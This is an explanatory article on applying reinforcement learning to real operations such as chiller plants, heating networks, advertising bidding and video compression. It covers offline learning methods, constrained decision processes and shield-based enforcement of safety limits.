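# Reinforcement learning in real operations: safety constraints and generalisation in energy, logistics and healthcare

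## What is reinforcement learning, and how do real operations differ from benchmarks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to maximise the total reward. Unlike supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, reinforcement learning does not require anyone to supply the right answer for each situation.

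Researchers developed most reinforcement learning techniques on board games, video games and simulated robots. Engineers have since tried them on real operations such as cooling plants, inventory systems, ride-hailing services and courses of medical treatment. Unlike in a game, a bad move in a cooling plant can do harm, such as overheating a building. Conditions in the plant also change as the equipment ages, even while the program is still learning how to run it.

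### A chiller plant as a decision problem

Many large buildings use a chiller plant for cooling. Pumps send cold water around the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool the water again, and outdoor towers release the heat. In most plants, a rule-based program decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature, for a lower-level controller to hold. That program is the incumbent, meaning the controller, rule or human practice that ran the operation before a learned controller arrived. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used a learned controller to make those decisions at two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building.

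They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for such problems, which has five parts. The state is what the controller observes, here 50 measurements of temperatures, water flow and equipment status, refreshed every five minutes. The action is what it can change, here 12 values made up of setpoints and on/off commands. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses over the next five minutes, so using less energy scores higher. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the plant moves to state s′ after action a in state s. No one has an explicit form of this function for a real building, because it depends jointly on the machines, the weather and the occupants. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

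"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain all the past information relevant to what happens next. Luo and colleagues concede that their 50 measurements may not satisfy it.

A policy, written π, is the rule that chooses an action from the state, and it is often a neural network. Training aims to maximise the expected return, the total of the rewards over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

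With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a unit of energy used an hour from now counts for about 89 per cent of a unit used now. The controller in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead, or a little over eight hours. The return matters more than the immediate reward because some actions bring benefits only later. A heating plant that burns extra gas to fill a heat store earns a low reward at first but recovers the loss when energy prices rise. Luo and colleagues instead set γ to 1 and counted energy over a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers find this easier to understand than discounting.

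A value function gives the expected return under a policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy makes every decision from then on. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone with a good estimate of Q can control the plant by taking the available action with the highest value. A common learning method therefore alternates between estimating Q for the current policy from its results and shifting the policy towards actions with higher Q.

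Those estimates depend on which actions the controller has tried. If it always takes the action it currently rates highest, it never tests whether another would work better, so it must sometimes explore. The chiller controller explored on a real plant with people in the building. It first screened out actions it predicted would break a limit, then occasionally favoured those for which its models predicted different effects.

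### What a benchmark supplies

A benchmark is a standard task on which researchers compare algorithms. In reinforcement learning it is usually a simulator, which runs faster than real time, often in many copies at once. It restarts after every failure, so mistakes have no real-world consequences. The task's designers have already defined the reward as a formula, and the dynamics, meaning how states follow from actions, stay the same throughout training. Observations are complete and arrive without delay.

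Real operations generate far less data than benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, a 2025 review, reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions to reach a usable policy. A plant that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so it would take about nine and a half years to reach one million. The facility managers in the chiller project expected the learned controller to match the existing one within a few weeks.

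Under favourable conditions, reinforcement learning can produce a program that beats champion human players, as it did in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that this program trained entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy. It could crash any number of times during training. Opponents varied from race to race, but the controls, scoring and physics stayed essentially the same, so nobody had to retrain it.

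### The nine challenges

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine reasons why methods that excelled in simulators were slow to reach working systems. *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021) reorders the nine and adds formal definitions and experiments. Most operations face more than one of them.

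The first challenge on the 2021 list is learning from limited samples. Cooling equipment responds slowly, and drug therapies are slower still, with single steps that can last months. Past records can make up part of the shortage, but learning from fixed logs, known as offline reinforcement learning, is also a challenge. The logs show only the results of choices made by the behaviour policy, which is whatever made the earlier decisions. At the chiller sites, the rule-based program was fully deterministic, so many actions in the logs never varied. Models trained on those logs often predicted from the state alone, which made them useless for choosing between actions.

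Delays occur in sensors, equipment and the reward. A patient may respond to a treatment hours or months after it begins. In the chiller plant, a new flow rate takes effect within about five minutes, whereas the order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues excluded that order from the learned controller's actions because its timescale differed so much from the rest.

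The controller also has to produce each action within the control cycle, which is called real-time inference. The cycle lasts milliseconds for a system that recommends videos and one minute for the chiller plant. Large state and action spaces make this deadline harder to meet. If each of the 12 action values had only five options, there would be 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations to compare. The chiller controller sampled 100,000 permissible combinations at each step and scored those.

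Sensors never measure everything that affects a plant, and the plant's behaviour changes over time. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and lower its efficiency, which jumps back up when someone cleans them. Temperature readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat partial observability and non-stationarity (dynamics that change over time) as a single challenge, because unmeasured wear looks in the data like a change in the plant's behaviour.

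A safety constraint is a limit the controller must respect whatever the reward, such as a maximum temperature or dose. Enforcing such limits requires stating them mathematically in advance. A facility manager can tell whether a given situation is acceptable, but listing every unacceptable one beforehand is harder. The chiller controller had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. At times the constraints on actions contradicted one another and left no permissible action.

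The reward can be just as hard to write down. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a learned controller on the heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a testbed for industrial energy systems. The controller should keep costs down, deliver heat at the required temperature, use fuel efficiently, limit wear on the machines and emit little carbon dioxide. Only some of these goals have a price, so the engineers had to put a price on each degree below the required temperature, using the existing rule-based controller's behaviour as a reference.

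Explainability is the last of the nine. Operators want to understand what a controller is doing before they trust it, and they need to trace the cause after a fault. The learned controller at the factory left one of the two combined heat and power units permanently off and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. It ran stably, but the rule-based program did nothing similar, and Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may not accept such behaviour.

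### How far performance fell in the 2021 experiments

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested every challenge except explainability by adding disturbances to four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body walk. They trained each of two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes per task, with five random seeds. Without the disturbances, the best scores came close to 1,000.

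The disturbances had quite different effects when applied one at a time. Scores fell as the delay to actions or observations grew to 20 steps. Delaying rewards did less harm. On most tasks, scores did not drop much until the delay reached about 100 steps, though they dropped sooner on the humanoid task. Sensors that stuck at one value or dropped out lowered the final scores significantly. Adding irrelevant measurements to the state made little difference to the final scores, though it sometimes slowed learning.

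The researchers took D4PG policies trained on the undisturbed tasks and altered the dynamics of the bodies those policies controlled, for example by lengthening the pole or changing the friction at the feet. In many cases the policy failed completely. These changes are a small laboratory example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a policy is used and those in its training data.

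To study constraints, the team first counted how often policies trained only on the task reward broke limits on joint angles, speeds and contact forces. Violations rose as the limits tightened. They then mixed constraint satisfaction into the reward, r = (1 − α) × task reward + α × constraints satisfied. Raising α soon reduced violations, but raising it too far quickly hurt task performance.

Scores fell most steeply when the disturbances were combined. The "easy" combination delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten, added mild noise and ten irrelevant measurements, varied the body slightly, and gave each sensor a 1 per cent chance of sticking or dropping out for a step. Each of these alone left the algorithms close to their best scores. D4PG's mean scores under the combinations were as follows.

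| Task | Undisturbed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did no better. Its humanoid score went from 788 to about 1 under the easy combination.

The table measures how hard it is to learn under these disturbances with standard tools, since the algorithms trained inside the disturbed tasks and had no special provision for them. It does not predict what would happen in a building. Stability also matters. The four-legged body, the most stable of the four, lost 21 per cent of its score under the easy combination, while the humanoid, the least stable, lost 89 per cent. A water circuit that warms slowly tolerates errors better than a body that can fall over. The interaction between faults probably does carry over to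 buildings. Faults that are harmless one at a time can make learning fail when they occur together, as they usually do in a working plant.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Both algorithms date from 2018, and researchers have since worked directly on many of the nine challenges. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method that learns from delay-free logs but can still handle delays in use, by inferring the present state from out-of-date observations. However, its tests are again simulated movement and navigation tasks.

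Benchmarks have moved closer to operations too. The NeoRL2 benchmark draws on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, and includes long delays, outside disturbances and small datasets. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports a new algorithm with the best score on four of NeoRL2's seven datasets. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) ran popular algorithms on power-grid control tasks and concluded that such physical systems still need new algorithms.

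Luo and colleagues met several of the nine challenges at their two sites and identified two more. One was the mixture of fast and slow effects already described. The other was that plants can have separate operating modes. In cold weather, some can cool their water without running the chillers' compressors, which changes the available actions and limits. The project also showed that a team can work around such problems on a real plant, with a good deal of help from cooling engineers.

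At the research factory, engineers trained a controller in a simulation calibrated against the real heating network, then compared it with a rule-based controller in both settings. In a two-day check, the simulation's totals for electricity and gas were off by 6 and 5 per cent. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller had lower costs than the rule-based one (7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour) and a smaller average temperature shortfall (0.9 against 1.1 kelvin). Over three days on the real network, it did worse on both measures, with costs of 8.6 against 8.3 cents and a shortfall of 3.5 against 1.1 kelvin. Its total reward was also lower, at −297 against −95.

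Three days is a short trial, and the two real runs began from different states, so the gap in cost may mean little. A shortfall three times as large is harder to explain by chance. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the simulated performance did not fully transfer to the real system, even with a calibrated model from a specialised software library.

### Too little interaction and too much change

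Gazi and colleagues attribute the gap between research and practice to two difficulties. In many settings, the learner cannot interact extensively with its target environment or with a faithful simulator of it. Many environments also change so much between deployments that people have to redesign the learning system rather than just retrain it.

Their survey concentrates on systems that interact with people. A typical example is a phone app that uses measurements such as heart rate and reported stress to decide whether to send a health prompt at a given moment. Every prompt is an experiment on the user. Badly timed prompts are a burden, and a user who deletes the app provides no more data. Records from earlier users help only in part, because the next group may respond differently.

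The second difficulty is that a few years of medical and technical change may alter the variables themselves, so that the old state, actions or reward no longer describe the problem. This goes beyond non-stationarity in the nine-challenge list, which mostly concerns familiar variables that start to behave differently. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mentioned evolving state and action spaces in 2021, but only as a possible addition to their nine challenges. Industrial plants have the same problem. At the research factory, a new machine or electricity tariff may force engineers to rework the simulation, retrain the controller and search again for suitable training settings.

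For this reason, Gazi and colleagues describe practical reinforcement learning as a cycle in which the system learns while in use, people analyse the collected data between deployments, and their findings shape the next version. The Gran Turismo program was finished when its training ended, but a system in this cycle needs money and staff for as long as it runs. An estimate of its benefits that stops at the first deployment leaves out those costs.

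### What counts as a deployment

Work described as "real-world" varies widely in how close it comes to actual operations. For example, a trading policy can learn from years of real market records without ever placing an order. To show that a system was deployed, the people responsible need to document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how they measured its effects. A fallback is the trusted controller or person that takes over when the learned policy has no acceptable action or someone switches it off.

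Many papers with "real-world" in their titles or claims do not meet this standard because they report only results from a simulator or a backtest, which scores a policy on historical records. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies of reinforcement learning for connected devices, a field that includes building automation and traffic management, still take place in simulation. It cites a smart-home heating and cooling controller that saved energy in its authors' own simulator but was not tested outside it. In industrial energy, Lademann and colleagues found very few studies that had controlled real equipment.

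The chiller project documents most of what the standard requires. The learner chose setpoints and on/off commands, while existing low-level controllers ran the machines. It learned from the plant's own data and retrained every day. The building management system checked each action for safety, could alter it, and could switch back to the rule-based program. To measure the effect, the team ran a switchback test, alternating the new and old controllers daily at each site for about three months. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. These live experiments on working buildings are strong evidence of the new controller's effect, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform over years of routine service.

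The heating network at the research factory also provides live evidence, with a rule-based fallback that took over whenever the buffer store's temperature left its permitted range. But the researchers set the heat demand themselves and ran the comparison for three days in a facility built for experiments, so this was a field trial. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical, organisational and economic obstacles in a factory that has to keep up production.

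## How can a controller learn without experimenting on the live system?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need years of data from a building. Methods that also learn a model of the building shorten this to 6 to 12 months, according to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a simulation study of heating and cooling control. The occupants would still have to put up with the controller's mistakes during that time.

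Engineers can train the policy in a simulator, train it offline on records of past operation, or vary the live system's usual decisions slightly and learn from the results. Some projects combine all three.

### Training in a simulator

A policy trained in a simulator learns from the simulator's errors as well as its physics. For buildings, engineers often build the simulator by describing the geometry, materials and equipment in a physics program such as EnergyPlus.

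Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a policy only in simulation to heat a family house in Madrid with 13 heating zones. Every half hour, the policy set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the underfloor valves. It then controlled the heating in the occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Temperatures stayed close to the ranges the occupants had chosen, with some overshoots that the team attributed mainly to sunshine.

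The team had to revise the simulator several times. Two measurements used in training were unavailable in the house, so the team retrained the policy without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed from the weather file. Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, which the original model did not allow for. The trial was also short, took place in mild weather and had no conventional controller for comparison. It is evidence that a simulator-trained policy can run a real house, but not that the policy saves energy there.

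*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an older count by Wang and Hong, in which only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists three ways to reduce the mismatch between a simulator and a real particle accelerator: varying the simulator's parameters during training, fitting them to measurements, or briefly retraining the controller on real data.

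If the physics is too hard to write down, a team can try to build the simulator from logs. This works only if the team can tell from the logs what a different action would have done. Alibaba can do this for its advertising auctions, because it can use a complete record of an auction to work out what any other bid would have won. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that Alibaba's simulator processed 200 billion auctions in about two hours. In a live test on a thousand competing advertisers, the resulting policy raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 13 per cent over the existing keyword bidding.

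Logs from a building are less informative. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for hotel cooling valves that based each prediction on the seven most similar moments on record. The existing controller opened a valve when a room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms occurred together in the records. On some units, the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened and rise as it closed. After correcting the simulator several times, the team abandoned it and trained the controller directly on the records.

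### Why learning from logs overestimates untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning needs no simulator, only records of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. Most methods learn the value function Q by moving each estimate towards the Bellman target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target for an action is its immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state s′. The reward and the next state come from the logs. But the best action is chosen from every action available in s′, including those that the behaviour policy never took there. The value estimates for those actions are extrapolated from other records and may be badly wrong.

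Suppose the logs contain only one action in state s′, and the learner correctly estimates its value as 10. It estimates the value of an untried action as 14, when the true value is 6. The policy picks the untried action because its estimate is the highest, and would earn 6 in use instead of 10. The error also spreads to earlier decisions. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for the preceding action becomes 1 + 0.99 × 14 = 14.86, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

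On a live system, the policy would try the action, receive about 6 and lower its estimate. Offline, it never gets that result, so further training on the same logs cannot correct the error. An underestimate does less harm here, because if the learner had put the untried action at 2, the policy would have stayed with the logged one. Taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, so even errors that average zero across actions push the values upwards.

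Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical data, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the learner received a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

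### How offline methods limit the error

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. A generative model trained on the logs proposes actions that the behaviour policy was likely to take in the current state. Another network can adjust these proposals slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q. In the example, the untried action should not appear among the proposals, so the policy keeps the action worth 10. For finite problems without randomness, they proved that this approach does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the logs. However, the method can miss better actions, since an untried action truly worth 20 would not appear among the proposals either.

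Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves every action available but lowers the estimates for untried ones. For each logged state s and action a, a common version minimises

½ (Q(s, a) − y)² + α [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The squared term keeps the logged action's estimate near its Bellman target. The term in brackets is the penalty, and α sets its weight. The log of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. In the example it is about 14.02, so the bracket equals about 4.02. Training can shrink it by lowering the 14, because no record supports that value, while the squared term resists changes to the 10. By the time the untried action's estimate has fallen to 8, the bracket is down to about 0.13 and the policy prefers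 the logged action.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. However, the penalty lowers the estimated values of good untried actions along with bad ones, and a heavy penalty leaves the policy little different from the incumbent. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this excess pessimism by calculating targets over several logged steps instead of one. Their evidence comes from D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks.

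Implicit Q-learning learns values without evaluating untried actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Bellman target with V(s′), an estimate of what the better logged actions are worth in the next state. They fit V by minimising an asymmetric squared error. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the error is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one.

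For example, if two actions worth 10 and 4 appear equally often in the logs, their average is 7, but τ = 0.9 gives V = 9.4. An untried action with a false estimate of 14 has no effect on V. The policy then learns by imitating the logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V. Unlike plain imitation, this method can combine good stretches from different records into a sequence that no single record contains.

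However, V can never exceed the value of the best logged action, and good actions that are rare in the logs have little effect on it. If the action worth 10 made up only 1 per cent of the records in the example, V would be 4.5. Raising τ would help, but choosing τ or α well requires judging the resulting policies, which is hard to do from past records alone.

The hotel project's offline learner overestimated values on real building data. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of operation through an early version, its value estimates stuck at their permitted limit and its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the installed policy's. The team then added a penalty for departing from the installed policy and tied the value estimates to recorded returns. Since September 2026, their earlier, simulator-trained policy has run in shadow mode on 104 units, calculating valve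 positions that the building does not carry out. The offline learner has not controlled the valves either, so its effect on comfort and energy is still unknown. The section on energy deployments covers a data-centre cooling system that learned offline.

### Small experiments on the live system

All these offline methods need logs that contain some actions better than the incumbent's usual choice. Logs from a deterministic incumbent, like the one at the chiller sites, may contain few of them. Adding slight random variation to the incumbent's actions supplies such actions. The variation lowers performance somewhat while it lasts, and it is suitable only where small departures are harmless and decisions are frequent enough to show the effects of those departures.

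Two cases in Rawat's survey show the value of such data. YouTube trained a recommendation model partly on data from 5 per cent of traffic, where choices were randomised. Watch time was 0.07 per cent higher than with training on the same amount of data without randomisation. Facebook trained the first version of a policy for sending notifications entirely on the previous system's logs. In live comparisons, the policy at first matched that system, then improved as daily retraining added the results of its own decisions.

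Learning almost entirely on real equipment is feasible when trials are short and failures do little harm, but in a building trials are slow and failures do more harm. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained two robot platforms on six tasks, with one demonstration per task. Because wrong value estimates could keep driving a robot away from its target, their software guided it back when it strayed more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, unless that meant going backwards. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a USB plug in 50 out of 50 attempts with the guidance switched off. An existing method without the guidance, but with 20 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 out of 50. Hanging up a spoon took 35 minutes to learn.

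### Meta's bidding system

Meta combined live exploration, offline learning and a simulator to improve the program that bids in advertising auctions on behalf of its customers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the project, and Rawat's survey also covers it in detail. The existing program set each campaign's bid once a minute, using a formula with a couple of dozen parameters. The team kept the formula and used reinforcement learning only to find better parameters, because customers want to understand how the program spends their money and because even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours at Meta's scale.

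To collect varied data, the team multiplied each bid by 1 + ε, where ε was random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent. About 95 per cent of bids therefore stayed within 10 per cent of their usual level, and a cap limited changes to 50 per cent. The team made the noise proportional because bids differ by several orders of magnitude, so noise of a fixed size would have been too large for the small bids and hardly changed the large ones.

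This lowered performance by about half a per cent during two weeks of data collection on a small share of traffic, which was close to the most Meta would accept. The team obtained records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns, or 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

They then trained new parameters offline with conservative Q-learning. They calculated the penalty only for bids within 50 per cent of the formula's output, since bids outside that range would never occur. To choose the penalty weight, they trained policies on simulated data and tested them in Meta's internal auction simulator, using 1,000 simulated campaigns per test.

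| Penalty weight α | Training | Gain over the original parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unstable | Swings abruptly |
| 0.01 | Unstable | Swings abruptly |
| 0.1 | Stable | Above 0.5% after 400,000 training steps |
| 1.0 | Too restrictive | Marginal |

The overestimates made training erratic when the penalty was weak, and the parameters barely changed when it was heaviest. The team used α = 0.1 on the production data and compared the new parameters with the original ones in two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions. The new parameters improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17 per cent in the test before launch (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30) and by 0.16 per cent in the test after launch (0.03 to 0.27). Both gains were about a third of the simulator's estimate.

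Even so, the gains could quickly make up for the losses from exploration. If exploration had covered 5 per cent of traffic, for example, a 0.17 per cent gain across all traffic would have made up for two weeks of losses in about two days, not counting the engineers' time. Korenkevych and colleagues expected only modest gains because they had kept the old formula and because offline learning is reliable only near the behaviour policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a later, related approach in which the learner sets the controller's parameters separately for each campaign.

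Few operations could check the result the way Meta did. With a hundredth of the traffic, the confidence intervals would be about ten times as wide, and a gain of 0.17 per cent would be impossible to tell from chance.

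## How are safety limits enforced?

Some safety limits apply to the action itself, such as Meta's cap on its experimental bids or a maximum drug dose. Software can enforce these by blocking any value above the limit, without predicting what the action will do. Many limits in real operations apply to results instead, such as the temperature of a server room half an hour from now. A controller can stay within those limits only by predicting the result of each action.

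In the chiller project, Luo and colleagues had to handle limits on both actions and later sensor readings. They guaranteed the action limits by discarding every combination of actions that broke one. They concluded that it was impossible to guarantee the limits on sensor readings and relied on predictions instead.

### Why a penalty in the reward is a weak safeguard

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks a limit. It needs no model of the process being controlled and works with any learning algorithm, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

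Suppose letting a server room overheat saves €6 of electricity an hour. If the penalty is €5 an hour, the policy with the highest return overheats the room permanently. If the penalty is €500 and the room has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the limit in any hour, it pays to spend up to €10 an hour on extra cooling to remove that chance. A penalty of €10 would prevent deliberate overheating at today's electricity prices but fail if they doubled. Luo and colleagues found specific penalty values very hard to elicit, and designed their controller to work without them.

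A learner also learns nothing from a penalty until it has incurred one. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner trained with penalties must enter enough unsafe states to find out which actions cause them. In a data centre, a common class of server tolerates air of up to 32°C, and hotter air may shut machines down and interrupt the service.

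Even a well-chosen penalty guarantees nothing once training ends. The policy may meet states unlike those in its training data, or it may act safely but neglect its task. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) say that penalty methods can still be useful where unsafe actions do no major damage.

### Constrained decision processes and Lagrangian training

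A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. Alongside the reward r, each step has a cost c, for example 1 for every hour above the maximum temperature and 0 otherwise. The task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the expected value and d is the budget for the total cost. The operator now states how much violation is acceptable and no longer has to price it.

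Lagrangian training finds the price automatically. Writing J_r for the expected return and J_c for the expected total cost, it looks for the policy π and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that solve

max over π, min over λ: J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy with λ as the penalty per unit of cost, then adjusts λ according to how far the policy missed the budget:

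λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of one violating hour per hundred, η = 0.5 and λ = 4, λ rises to 5 if the current policy violates the limit for three hours per hundred. If the next policy violates it for 0.6 hours per hundred, λ falls to 4.8. At the end of a successful search, either the policy just meets the budget or λ is zero because the limit does not constrain the policy.

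Adjusting λ during training removes the need to guess the penalty weight, but it doesn't prevent violations during training, since λ rises only after the policy has exceeded its safety limit. The updates to λ and the policy also interfere with each other. If λ changes too fast, the policy swings between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour, and if it changes too slowly, the violations continue for longer.

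### A video encoder that no single multiplier suited

A video encoder decides how strongly to compress each frame. Stronger compression saves data but lowers picture quality. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to make this choice for VP9, a video format that YouTube uses widely. They used MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. For each frame, the controller picked a compression setting from 0 to 255. It had to maximise the whole video's quality while keeping the bitrate, the amount of data per second, under a target set by the user.

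The team first tried Lagrangian training, which penalises the use of extra data. The right penalty differs with every video and every bitrate target, because a static interview fits within a given bitrate more easily than a football match. The team needed several rounds of tuning to get one stable version, and it performed badly.

Their alternative, self-competition, uses no penalty weight. For each pair of video and target, the software keeps running averages of the controller's quality and its overshoot, the amount by which it exceeded the target. A new attempt scores +1 if it beats this record and −1 if it does not. The software compares overshoot first, and considers quality only when both the attempt and the record are within the target. Hard videos have weaker records to beat, so the scoring adapts to each video's difficulty. A variant also rewards a lower bitrate when quality cannot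 improve.

The team compared the controllers with the rate control built into libvpx, the standard VP9 software, on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine target bitrates.

| Controller | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero, Lagrangian | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| MuZero, self-competition | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
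| MuZero, self-competition variant | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

The Lagrangian version looks tolerable in the first column, but almost all its overshoots were large, and most of its other videos used far less data than allowed. A penalty that is too low for some videos and too high for the rest would be expected to produce this pattern. At equal quality, the Lagrangian version needed over three times as much data as libvpx, whereas self-competition needed 4.7 per cent less than libvpx and the variant 6.3 per cent less.

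The new controller reduced the bitrate by an average of 4 per cent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, according to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022). Rawat warns against confusing this figure with the 6.3 per cent from the test clips. DeepMind gives no figure for overshoots on live traffic.

Even the best version exceeded its target on about one video in six, which is acceptable here because a slight overshoot only wastes some data. The training method also suits video better than buildings, because software can encode the same clip repeatedly, while operators cannot rerun a day in an office building.

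### What an average limit permits

The budget in a constrained decision process applies to an expected total, and very different histories can have the same total. A budget of one violating hour per hundred allows an average of ten in every 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks. The policy could exceed the limit in ten separate hours, days apart, or for ten hours in a row. The separate hours would cause a few complaints in an office, while the ten-hour excursion might ruin the stock in a medicine store. A count of hours also treats 28°C and 40°C as equal violations, unless the designer gives more weight to larger excesses.

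Some designers instead limit the probability of a violation over a period: P(limit broken during the period) ≤ δ. The length of the period matters a great deal, because even a small chance per step adds up. If each five-minute step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, and violations are independent, about one day in four will have at least one. In practice violations tend to cluster, so they affect fewer days but last longer.

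The strictest form requires the limit to hold at every step. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it ensures this during both training and use. This guarantee requires disturbances to have a known maximum size, because a large enough disturbance can defeat any controller. Their search found 47 papers on such methods, six of them on power systems. Buildings and medicine were not among the application categories.

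### Checking each action before it runs

Provably safe methods test an action against a model before the system carries it out. An action passes if every state it could lead to is within the limits and still offers at least one action that passes. If the system starts in such a state and takes only actions that pass, it will always have a safe action available.

Suppose a server room has a limit of 27°C. In each step, the servers warm it by 0.8°C, other influences add or remove up to 0.2°C, and cooling at level a, between 0 and 1, lowers the temperature by a degrees. From 26.6°C, the highest possible temperature after the next step is

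26.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 − a = 27.6 − a

so any cooling level of at least 0.6 keeps the room within the limit. It also leaves a safe option for the following step, because full cooling cancels the worst-case warming of 1.0°C. Now suppose the learned policy would prefer a level of 0.4.

An action mask removes every level below 0.6 before the policy chooses, so the policy cannot select an unverified action. For this to work, the software must find most of the safe actions quickly. It can check a short list of actions one by one, but for continuous settings it often has to use a simplified region that leaves out some safe actions. If only a few remain, the policy has little to learn from.

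A shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that fails. The replacement may be a random verified action or a fixed emergency action such as full cooling. Alshiekh and colleagues built one of the earliest shields in 2018. It checked actions against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. This method can guarantee any rule written in that language. However, the work of preparing the shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small systems with distinct states.

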